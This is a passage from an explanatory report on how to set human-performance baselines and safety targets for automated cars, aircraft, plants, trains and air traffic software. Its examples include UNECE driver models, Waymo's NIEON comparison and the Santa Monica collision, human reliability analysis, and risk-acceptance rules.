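
UNECE's other model, the anticipation model, represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It first checks whether the other car, moving sideways, will reach the automated car's path before the automated car has passed it. If so, the model compares the gap with two safety distances. The longer one allows for the other car braking hard to a stop, and the shorter one assumes that the other car will keep its present speed.

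The modelled driver brakes at up to 4 m/s², which the annex treats as comfortable, when the gap is inside the longer distance, and at up to 6 m/s² when it is inside the shorter one. The driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks and has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds.

The two models can behave very differently. In the example of a car at 60 km/h and another cutting in at 40 km/h, the anticipation model starts to brake at any gap below about 42 metres. If the other car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the model brakes at about 3.7 m/s², which passengers would notice. The reaction model treats a cut-in as dangerous only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their present speeds. Here that means a gap of less than 11 metres, so it does nothing at 30 metres, when a collision is more than five seconds away.

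Both modelled drivers would avoid a collision from 30 metres if the other car kept its speed, but the one that has not slowed down would have less room if the other car then braked. UNECE presents both models as simulations of a competent and careful driver and lets people use either for guidance, although only one of them brakes in this situation.

### Comparing the models with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) was the first study to test either model against what people do in real emergencies. It used 38 near-crashes recorded in SHRP2, a study of everyday driving, in which another vehicle cut in and the driver avoided a collision. The researchers reconstructed each event in a simulation, replaced the human driver with one of the models, and compared the outcomes.

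Both models differed considerably from the people they were meant to represent. The reaction model did not behave like a competent and careful driver, while the anticipation model seemed overly careful. Olleja and colleagues conclude that such models need substantial improvement to be included in regulations. They suggest adding a component that reflects how urgent a situation is, and testing the models on every type of scenario they are meant to cover, using several measures of safety.

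Near-crashes are a sensible test because a real person has already shown that the collision was avoidable. But they are a biased sample because they leave out attentive drivers who reacted reasonably and still crashed, which may make human drivers look better than they are. This bias could explain part of the reaction model's poor results, but not why the anticipation model was more careful than drivers who had all avoided the crash.

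The overly careful model would be a stricter test of whether the software avoids the car in front. But if a regulator chose it as a precaution, manufacturers might tune their cars to brake as readily as the model does, which would make collisions from behind more likely.

### Learning the driver from data

Engineers could instead train a computer model of human driving on recordings. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a "driver foundation model", a large general-purpose model trained on human driving. They object that existing benchmark models follow fixed rules and can handle interactions between only one to three road users, when a busy junction easily has more.

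The data come from drones that hover over a stretch of road and film everyone on it. Software then extracts each road user's position, speed and direction. By January 2026 the collection had more than 7.5 million of these tracks, recorded at sites including junctions, roundabouts, slip roads and icy roads. Drones can film vehicles that would be hidden from a car's own cameras, and the people they film are driving normally.

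The proposed model would estimate the range of human responses to a situation rather than a single reaction time. A developer could then see, for example, whether an automated car brakes earlier or later than 95% of people. A regulator who wants to set the standard above the average driver could choose a percentile.

Zhang and colleagues offer a plan without test results, and using it to set safety targets raises two difficulties. First, drone video cannot show whether a driver is drunk or looking at a phone, so a model trained on it would learn from the whole mixture of drivers. Selecting the fast reactions afterwards would not fully solve this, because an attentive driver may have a good reason to wait. Second, emergencies are rare even among millions of tracks. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating synthetic examples of rare situations, but these would contain no real human reaction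 to check the model against.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its software with a modelled driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"). This idealised driver is sober, awake and already looking at the hazard when it develops. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no human is this consistently attentive.

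Waymo's researchers measure this driver's response time from the moment events begin to depart from what an attentive driver would have expected. They estimate the delay from recorded human responses, rather than fixing it as Regulation 157 does at 1.15 seconds. The modelled driver responds quickly when a car lurches sideways, and later when a car drifts slowly towards the lane marking, because the evidence takes longer to build up. This accounts for some of the urgency that the UN models leave out, but somebody has to judge what the driver would have expected and when that expectation failed. Moving the starting point by a few tenths of a second can change whether the modelled human crashes.

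### Sixteen reconstructed conflicts

Scanlon and colleagues used NIEON to examine how Waymo's system would have responded in fatal crashes. They used reconstructions of crashes between human drivers over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, within Waymo's operating area. They simulated the cases in which Waymo's car would be the responder, meaning that another road user had started the conflict. The system entered 16 such conflicts.

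| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe, but not the sixth. Since it prevented collisions in the other ten conflicts, Waymo's advantage in injury risk must come from those six. A difference of two prevented collisions is small, and a few more cases could change the percentages noticeably. The more robust result is that an attentive human would also have prevented most of these deadly crashes.

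Scanlon and Kusano worked for Waymo and tested its system with a model that Waymo had developed. Regulators should therefore ask for the tests to be repeated independently, especially because small assumptions about timing strongly affect the results of these simulations.

The choice of cases also limits the conclusion, because every conflict came from a crash that human drivers had failed to avoid. These situations are known to be hard for people, so they cannot show how the software handles situations that people find easy, such as waiting behind a school bus or turning back from a flooded road. An independent test would need to include near-crashes that people avoided and ordinary situations in which software has already gone wrong.

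Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once in one, and their study covers the second. Even a perfect simulation of these 16 conflicts would therefore estimate only the chance of failure per demand, not how often demands arise. A driver has some control over that frequency through speed, distance and choice of route.

Waymo's system left 7% of the serious-injury risk in these conflicts, compared with 16% for NIEON, the modelled attentive driver. This advantage would disappear if Waymo's cars entered similar conflicts about 2.3 times as often as the attentive driver did. Waymo's low crash rates make it unlikely that its cars enter conflicts that much more often than ordinary drivers do, but there is no such evidence for a comparison with a driver who is both attentive and cautious.

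### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary summary, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

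Santa Monica police said the student had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo defended its car by comparing it with a modelled human. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes the company as saying the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. According to Waymo's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Both impact speeds are Waymo's figures, and the NTSB summary gives only the speed before braking.

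The claim is physically plausible. With braking at 0.774 g, a car needs about 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph and about 3.3 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. At 17 mph, the extra 2.1 metres correspond to braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. Software that detects a child as soon as she begins to emerge could easily brake that much sooner than a person. A slower impact also benefits the child.

The objection is that a careful driver would have approached more slowly, and so would not have been in "the same situation". HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* asks whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there, whatever the posted limit. Drivers can expect children to get out of cars queued outside a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison gives the modelled human the same approach speed as the software, so it leaves out the choice of speed, which may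 have mattered most.

A rough calculation shows how much that decision could matter. Suppose the modelled human brakes at 0.774 g after a delay of 1.15 seconds, the values in Regulation 157, and hits the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17. The car must then have been about 10 metres from her when she came into view. With the distance and delay held constant, other approach speeds give these results:

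| Human driver's approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph, before any braking |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph |
| 14 mph | No impact |

An attentive person driving 3 mph slower than the car's 17 mph would have stopped in time, which would have been better for the girl than the software's faster reaction. This result hardly depends on the assumed delay, because for any delay between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, the highest speed at which the driver could stop is between 13.6 and 14.6 mph. On the same assumptions, Waymo's car would have stopped in time from a little over 16 mph.

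This calculation relies on hindsight, because it uses the distance at which the girl appeared. If she had stepped out five metres ahead, a person with the same reaction time could have stopped only from about 8 mph or less. Drivers cannot pass every parked car that slowly without obstructing traffic. The case for slowing down depends on the chance that a child will appear, which was unusually high on that street at that hour.

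In Waymo's favour, the table also shows that an attentive person driving at the site's 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before braking. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, argued in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe. The software may well have done better than the average driver on that street, but the 14 mph figure does not show that it met the different standard of a careful and competent driver.

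### The federal investigations

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation five days after the collision. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, and NHTSA planned to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the presence of children. It also planned to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

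The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The car's speed just before the girl appeared is therefore relevant to whether it had kept to the lower limit, as well as whether it was driving carefully.

Waymo has since answered a written request for information from NHTSA. In autumn 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentioned the January investigation but gave no outcome. The report was mainly about a new NHTSA inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix for school buses had worked, since most of the recorded violations happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its March summary and said it intended to issue safety recommendations.

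### Starting the test earlier

The most direct way to avoid such conflicts is to keep the cars away from schools while pupils are arriving or leaving. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides at those times, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Staying away prevents collisions with children there however slowly a car reacts, but a test that begins when a child steps into the road would not count this benefit, because it assumes that the car is already present.

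A fairer comparison would begin perhaps ten seconds earlier, when the queue of cars and the school are visible but the child is not. The software and the modelled human would each choose a speed and position before the child appeared. The tester would repeat the run with the child emerging at different distances, and many times with no child at all, so that a system could not pass by driving very slowly everywhere.

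Such a test needs a model of how careful people drive before anything has gone wrong. Neither Regulation 157's reaction model nor NIEON's response timing supplies one. UNECE's anticipation model comes closer, but it responds to vehicles already moving into the car's path, not to a child who might be hidden behind a vehicle. Researchers could begin by recording how fast driving examiners and other drivers of known competence pass schools at drop-off time. Until they have such data, a regulator can set a maximum approach speed for places where children are likely to be hidden, and check compliance without a model of a human driver.

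## Finding a baseline where accidents are rare or people prevent them

Road-safety researchers have data on hundreds of thousands of human crashes, but few other fields have so many accidents to count. Slides from NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, report 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, or one in about 629,000 flights. An automated fleet would need to make nearly 1.9 million flights without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 13 years for a hundred aircraft each making four flights a day. A chemical plant may run from opening to closure without having the kind of accident its operators are there to prevent.

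Accident records also leave out recoveries, in which an operator stops a fault or error from becoming an accident. If a pilot notices a wrong altitude setting and corrects it, the aircraft lands normally and the error never appears in an accident database. This matters less for a robotaxi that already drives alone, because its crash rate includes the recoveries it failed to make. In other fields, engineers usually have to judge automation before it has an accident record. If they consider only the human errors it would remove, they overlook the recoveries it would have to make.

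### How removing human error can add accidents

Suppose an operator carries out 10,000 operations, and equipment faults occur in 100 of them. The operator recovers from 95 of the faults, and the other five become accidents. The operator's own mistakes cause another ten accidents. Automation doing the same job causes one accident of its own but recovers from only 50 of the faults.

| | Accidents caused | Faults not recovered | Total accidents |
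|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Automation | 1 | 50 | 51 |

An investigator who read all 15 accident reports would blame the operator for ten of the accidents, or two-thirds. If a manufacturer removed the operator to prevent those ten, accidents would more than triple. The automation would have to recover at least 86 of the 100 faults to do as well as the person. Investigators might also blame the operator for not recovering the other five faults, and so attribute all 15 accidents to human error.

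The comparison also depends on how often the equipment fails. With 20 faults instead of 100 and the same recovery rates, the person and the automation would each have 11 accidents. With fewer than 20 faults, the automation would be safer. A baseline for this kind of work therefore needs to include the rate of faults, the share of faults people recover from, and the number of accidents people cause.

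### "Human error causes most accidents"

Researchers have implicated human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, as Holbrook and Null note in a NASA poster. This figure covers only flights that ended in accidents and doesn't measure how often pilots prevented one. It therefore doesn't show that software would prevent four accidents in five, though advocates of automation can use it to suggest this.

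Holbrook and Null set it beside another figure, that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. They take this from PARC/CAST (2013), a working group that advised the US aviation regulator on flight-deck automation. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the American pilots' union, attributes the 20% to Line Operations Safety Audits, in which observers watch crews on ordinary flights. Applying both percentages to the ten years of jet flights gives NASA's comparison:

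| | Flights with an accident | Flights without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 310 | 48.8 million |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 78 | 195.2 million |

For every accident attributed to human error, there were about 157,000 flights on which a crew dealt with a malfunction and landed safely. If more than one in 157,000 of those flights would have crashed without the crew's actions, pilots prevented more accidents than they caused.

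That seems likely, but the data don't prove it. Many malfunctions are minor, and existing automation might have handled some of the others. The calculation also applies a percentage from one set of observed flights to flights worldwide. The 48.8 million figure is therefore a count of opportunities for recovery, not accidents prevented. Still, it shows why the 80% figure cannot establish that pilots make flying more dangerous. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Recognizing and Understanding Human Contributions to Aviation Safety*, Holbrook argues that without data on what people do to keep operations safe, designers rely on a small and unrepresentative sample.

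The good safety record of existing automation is also partly due to people who take over when it fails. Suppose an autopilot hands control to the pilots once in 10,000 hours, and they handle all but one in a thousand of these handovers. Accidents from this cause then occur once in 10 million hours, but could occur once in 10,000 hours with nobody to take over. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that current safety assurance relies on such transfers of control. Yet FlightGlobal quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as saying that most applicants for certification do nothing systematic to show that their assumptions about pilots are valid.

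### One pilot at the controls

Much of the second pilot's contribution on an airliner is helping to recover when something goes wrong. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for extended periods of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA set a target of "an equivalent or higher level of safety" for this arrangement and commissioned a study of whether it was achievable.

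A study completed in June 2025 compared flying with one pilot at the controls to flying with the usual two (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). Because no airline flies large jets with only one pilot at the controls, the researchers worked through a set of situations instead of comparing accident rates. For each situation, they asked what two pilots do and what would replace the missing one. EASA's *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, which describes the two-pilot side of the comparison, lists thirteen emergencies and other contingencies, including fire, engine failure, a fuel leak and the incapacitation of a pilot. The researchers also reviewed earlier studies, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator trials.

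Several of the second pilot's contributions proved hard to replace. In an older simulator study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. No single instrument could detect every form of incapacitation. One suggested substitute is for cabin crew to check on the pilot every 15 minutes. Even if they always recognised the problem, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a second pilot. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew.

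The sleeping pilot also cannot take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. Rutten and colleagues consider it unclear whether the sleeping pilot could wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

The other main concern was cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice once the second pilot returned. An accident count would not have recorded this error, but a baseline for a two-person crew has to include errors like it. If a lone pilot makes a certain mistake once in 100 flights and a colleague catches nine out of ten, the crew lets it through once in 1,000 flights. Software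 that only matched the lone pilot would let the mistake through ten times as often as the crew.

The trials give examples of what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe one set, which took place over nine days in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The crews faced a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. The "resting" pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar, knew that the rest period would end early, and returned about two minutes after the call. They had not really been asleep, and there were too few of them to support any statistical conclusion. In the other set, crews who had just ended a period of single-pilot flying handled an engine fire as well as crews who had been together, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the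 fire started.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that flying with one pilot at the controls is more dangerous. They reached this conclusion partly because manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so nobody could estimate how well those systems would work.

A two-pilot crew also sometimes has only one alert pilot. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up, while the other flies alone. Many pilots in the survey reported falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. A fair two-pilot baseline would include these lapses. However, the proposed arrangement leaves one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, and 80% of the crews in the fatigue trial reported high fatigue during such a period.

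EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend reduced-crew operations, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that the agency does not expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade.

Software that replaced a copilot would have to do more than fly the aircraft. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, lists radio calls, weather decisions and communication with the cabin among a copilot's jobs. In an emergency, a copilot must also be able to persuade a colleague who has settled on the wrong explanation, and to give way when the colleague is right. Each of these abilities can lead to a recovery, so a baseline that measured only how accurately people hold course and altitude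 would miss most of them.

### Estimating a plant operator's errors

In process and nuclear plants, engineers often estimate an operator's failure probability from tables, a practice called human reliability analysis. One early method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann published for the US nuclear regulator in 1983. The analyst divides a task into steps, gives each step a basic error probability, and adjusts it for stress and for how much one person's error makes another's more likely. HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Williams introduced in 1986, is quicker because the analyst can treat the task as a whole.

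In HEART, the analyst chooses the closest of a few general task types, each with a nominal error probability *p₀*, and then lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *m*. The analyst judges what share *a* of its full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the nominal probability by this factor for each condition:

(*m* − 1) × *a* + 1

Consider the operator of the pressure vessel, who has to cut the feed when an alarm sounds. The closest task type is moving a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, for which HEART gives a nominal probability of 0.003. The analyst's judgements here are hypothetical:

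| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Share that applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to notice and correct a mistake | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Inexperienced operator | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 |

0.003 × 3 × 2 × 1.3 = 0.023

This operator fails about once in 43 demands. If a real overpressure occurs every two years, the operator will fail to handle one about every 85 years, compared with every 2,000 years for the more reliable operator assumed earlier.

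The result is less precise than it looks. HEART gives a range of 0.0008 to 0.007 for this task type, which puts the final estimate anywhere between 0.6% and 5.5%. The analyst's choices can matter even more. Raising the share for lack of time from 0.2 to 0.5 doubles the estimate. If the analyst instead called this a simple task done rapidly or with little attention, the nominal probability would be 0.09 and the final estimate 70%, although that would partly count the haste twice. Two reasonable analysts can therefore differ by a factor of 30, so an estimate like this can't support a claim that software is 20% better than the operator.

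Time has an equally strong effect in THERP. Its standard curve for a control-room crew diagnosing an abnormal event gives a failure probability of 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. Each figure could be about ten times too high or too low. The baseline probability of human failure is therefore a hundred times higher for a fault that becomes dangerous in 10 minutes than for one that allows 30. Software could improve most on people in the fast cases, and the developer should not average them with the slow ones.

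THERP also guards against overestimating how much a second person reduces errors. Suppose each of two operators, working alone, would miss an alarm once in 50 times. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in 2,500 times. But they look at the same screens and may trust each other's judgement. If their errors are closely linked, THERP raises the second operator's chance of failure, once the first has failed, to halfway between the original 0.02 and 1. That gives 0.51, so both miss the alarm about once in 98 times.

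When engineers decide what protection a plant needs, they usually avoid such detail and assume that an operator's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten, which is at the very bottom of the integrity-level scale. Even this assumption normally requires a trained operator, enough time to act and a clear alarm that doesn't depend on the equipment that failed.

The figure of 0.1 is deliberately pessimistic, which makes it a poor baseline for automation. Underrating the operator leads an engineer to add protection, which makes the plant safer, but it leads a regulator to set an easier target for the software. If the operator really fails 2.3% of the time, software that fails 5% of the time would fail half as often as the 0.1 figure assumes the operator does, but more than twice as often as the operator actually does. A baseline for replacing people should therefore use a best estimate of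 their performance and, where that is uncertain, err towards overrating them.

Nuclear plants can narrow the uncertainty because their crews train in full-scale simulators. Instructors can introduce faults and record how many the crew recovers from and how quickly. Crews in a simulator expect trouble, so they probably respond better than they would on a quiet night shift. This bias is tolerable in a baseline because it makes the software's target harder to meet.

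### What a train driver sees

Accidents that train drivers prevent are recorded even less often. If a driver sounds the horn and a trespasser steps off the track, there may be no record. Engineers also cannot use collision rates to work out how well a camera needs to detect hazards, because those rates depend too much on fences and long stopping distances.

German researchers have instead derived a requirement for obstacle detection on driverless trains from train drivers' measured performance. This fits German railway law, which allows departures from recognised technical rules if the operator proves at least the same level of safety. Engineers can test how far away drivers notice a person on the line and how often they miss one, in daylight and darkness, without waiting for accidents.

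Such measurements can be turned into a requirement. Suppose a train travelling at 100 km/h brakes at 0.8 m/s² after a two-second delay, so it needs about 540 metres to stop. In daylight trials, drivers notice a person on the track from at least 600 metres in 70% of cases, from 300 to 600 metres in another 25%, and from less than 300 metres or not at all in 5%. To match them, the software would have to detect 70% of people by 600 metres and 95% by 300 metres. A requirement based only on the average distance would let a developer make up for missed people by detecting others from further away.

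Detecting a person at 300 metres is still worth requiring, even though the train would reach them at about 70 km/h. If the horn sounds as braking begins, the person has about ten seconds to get off the track. A simulation that counted only whether the train stopped in time would leave out this benefit, whether the driver or the software detected the person.

The conditions under which human drivers are tested affect the target. Drivers who know they are being tested will look harder for obstacles than drivers in the fourth hour of an uneventful shift. Testers could reduce this bias by placing a few obstacles in long simulated journeys. They also need to count false alarms, because a system could detect every obstacle by braking for anything that might be one. Software that checks the line ten times a second and wrongly sees an obstacle once in a million checks would brake unnecessarily about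 once every 28 hours.

### A trainee's exam for air traffic software

Aircraft collisions are too rare to measure how well air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Project Bluebird, a partnership between Britain's air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has instead assessed AI agents with tests adapted from those NATS gives its trainees, as Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

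NATS's basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a simulator. Bluebird's researchers rebuilt these in their own simulator, along with the exam exercises, which the software did not see in advance. In the exam, each program controlled traffic in a fictional piece of airspace for three runs of 30 minutes. Instructors graded its safety, control of aircraft, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors, and wrote down their reasons. A separate assessor then judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

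The researchers entered two programs in the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. The researchers revised Hawk and entered it again in August. The table shows which skills the assessor judged satisfactory.

| Program and exam date | Safety | Control of aircraft | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
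| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The safety failures are the most informative result, because counting only losses of separation would have given both programs a perfect score. The comments that Carvell and colleagues quote record no case of either program letting aircraft get closer than the minimum separation, which is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. But NATS also teaches controllers to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind does not create a conflict. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation in Hawk's runs.

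This is a practical way to obtain a baseline without accident data, but it relies on instructors agreeing about what good control looks like. To check this, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by software. The average correlation between instructors' scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers call this agreement strong, but a borderline candidate could still pass with some instructors and fail with others. The instructors agreed as much about software as about people, which suggests that their disagreements were not simply due to difficulty judging software.

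A pass would still have meant less for the software than for a trainee, because the researchers removed parts of the exam. The programs did not have to speak to pilots or check that pilots read instructions back correctly. They exchanged text in a fixed format and could send several messages at once, which a controller on a shared radio frequency cannot do. They also did not have to resolve conflicts by negotiating with neighbouring sectors, confirm the identity of arriving aircraft or handle aircraft without a working transponder. The researchers could also switch off the wind. Several of these omissions matter for recoveries. For example, a controller who hears a wrong read-back can correct the mistake before the aircraft moves.

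Even a program that passed the full exam would only have matched a beginner, since trainees who pass the basic course go on to further training before they control real traffic. The exam also provides little evidence, because 90 minutes without a loss of separation shows with 95% confidence only that such losses average fewer than two an hour in traffic of that kind. As with a driving test, examiners can accept such a short test only from people, because they can take people's other abilities for granted.

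Before Hawk's retest, the developers changed it in response to the assessor's comments, for example by making it identify conflicts earlier. If the August exam reused the January exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. A human trainee also learns from criticism, but an examiner has better reason to expect a trainee's improvement to carry over to different traffic.

Bluebird intends to examine more kinds of software. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) mentions five mature programs, including some that learn by trial and error and whose reasoning is hard to inspect. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans for instructors to judge another program on its interpretability as well as its other skills.

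For such programs, examiners should add tests that would be a waste of time with most people. They could run the same traffic hundreds of times with tiny changes in speed or position, to see whether any change turns a sound plan into a dangerous one. They could also introduce a false radar position, a pilot who turns the wrong way or an aircraft that stops responding, and count how many of these faults the software recovers from. Licensed controllers would have to face the same faults, since their recovery rate is the baseline the software needs to match.

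## Turning the comparison into a numerical target

Before an engineer can design brakes to be "as safe as a careful driver", somebody has to turn that goal into a maximum failure rate. Regulators and engineers have several rules for deciding how much risk to accept, but only some start from human performance.

### Rules for accepting a risk

| Rule | What a new system must achieve | Does it need a human baseline? |
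|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human operation | Yes |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon*, a French railway rule ("overall at least as good") | At least the overall safety of the system it replaces | Yes, if people operate the old system, but their errors are only part of its record |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | No more than a small addition to the lowest death rate of any age group | No |
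| As low as reasonably practicable | Risk so low that reducing it further would cost far more than it is worth | No |

According to Koopman and Widen, the German ethics commission that set out positive risk balance in 2017 accepted technically unavoidable risks as long as the balance was positive, and the German car industry has since made the rule its main guide. A regulator who wants more than a token gain has to add a margin. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) describe the baseline as a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a person. On that reading, a manufacturer cannot meet the target just by being safer than older cars.

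The French rule compares whole systems. On a hypothetical metro line, ten people die per decade, eight after falling from platforms and two because of drivers' errors. A new driverless line has platform doors, which cut deaths from falls to one per decade. Its software could cause nine deaths per decade, four and a half times as many as the drivers did, and the new line would still be as safe overall as the old one.

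Minimum endogenous mortality, also a railway rule, starts from the death rate of children aged about 5 to 15 in developed countries. Engineers usually take this to be 2 per 10,000 a year and let a new technical system add at most a twentieth of it, or 1 per 100,000. American roads kill about 11.6 people per 100,000 a year, so if automated cars did all the driving, they would have to be nearly 12 times as safe as human drivers. If they did a tenth of the driving, a death rate 14% lower than that of human drivers would be enough. The limit doesn't depend on how well people drive, but a developer needs to know how much people will use the system to turn the limit into a failure rate.

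According to Koopman and Widen, Britain's main criterion is that risk be reduced as low as reasonably practicable, while the United States and the EU require the absence of unreasonable risk. The British rule compares costs with benefits. If an extra sensor would cost a fleet £20 million and prevent 20 deaths, it would cost £1 million per death prevented. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the company has to fit the sensor, even if its cars are already ten times as safe as human drivers. If the sensor would prevent only one death, the company could reasonably refuse. The rule gives engineers no number in advance, but it works well alongside a comparison with humans, which can set the highest acceptable rate, while the cost test shows whether the developer should go lower.

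### Baseline divided by margin

When the target comes from human performance, the calculation is a division. With *B* for the baseline, *M* for the margin and *T* for the target:

*T* = *B* ÷ *M*

A system with a margin of 1 is as safe as people. One that is 20% safer has a margin of 1.25, one that is 50% safer has a margin of 2, and one that is 90% safer has a margin of 10. Percentages make large differences look small at the high end, where going from 90% to 95% safer doubles the margin to 20.

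If the estimated human accident rate is too high, the target will be too lenient, so a cautious regulator uses the low end of the plausible range. With 1,600 recorded human accidents, the low end of a 95% interval that accounts only for chance is about 5% below the estimate. With 16 accidents it is 43% below, and with four it is 73% below. A regulator who had data on only four accidents, and wanted to be confident that software was twice as safe as people, would have to set the target at about a seventh of the estimated human rate.

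Differences in method can affect the human baseline more than chance does. Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes in San Francisco is about 3.6 times the IIHS figure, even after correcting that figure for unreported injuries. A target of half the IIHS baseline is therefore about as strict as one-seventh of Waymo's.

The software's failure rate is also uncertain, and a regulator who assumes the pessimistic end of both ranges sets too strict a target. Suppose each figure could be wrong by a factor of two, for independent reasons. Taking the worst case for both gives a combined allowance of four, but both errors are unlikely to be that large and unfavourable at once. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, an allowance of 2 to the power √2, or about 2.7, gives the same confidence as the factor of two does for each figure alone. The regulator should state this allowance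 separately from the margin meant to give people better protection, because the allowance should shrink as data accumulate while the margin should stay.

Koopman and Widen suggest that a tenfold or larger margin could let analysts ignore minor differences between the vehicles and conditions they compare. But it would exclude systems that are safer than people by a smaller factor.

### From deaths per mile to deaths per hour

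Road statistics usually give deaths per mile, while engineers often state limits per hour. Converting one to the other requires an average speed:

deaths per hour = speed ÷ miles per death

Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles for the United States and one per 192 million for Britain. At 30 mph, driving 74 million miles takes about 2.5 million hours, so the American rate is about 4 deaths per 10 million hours. Driving 192 million miles takes 6.4 million hours, so the British rate is about 1.6 deaths per 10 million hours.

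A limit of one death per 10 million hours would require software to be four times as safe as human drivers in the United States but only 1.6 times as safe in Britain. This is reasonable because a fixed limit protects road users equally in both countries. A fixed margin over human drivers would allow the same car to kill 2.6 times as many people per mile in the United States as in Britain.

The assumed speed matters as much as the country. The table shows the margin implied by a limit of one death per 10 million hours:

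| Average speed | Margin over American drivers | Margin over British drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 2.0 | 0.8 |
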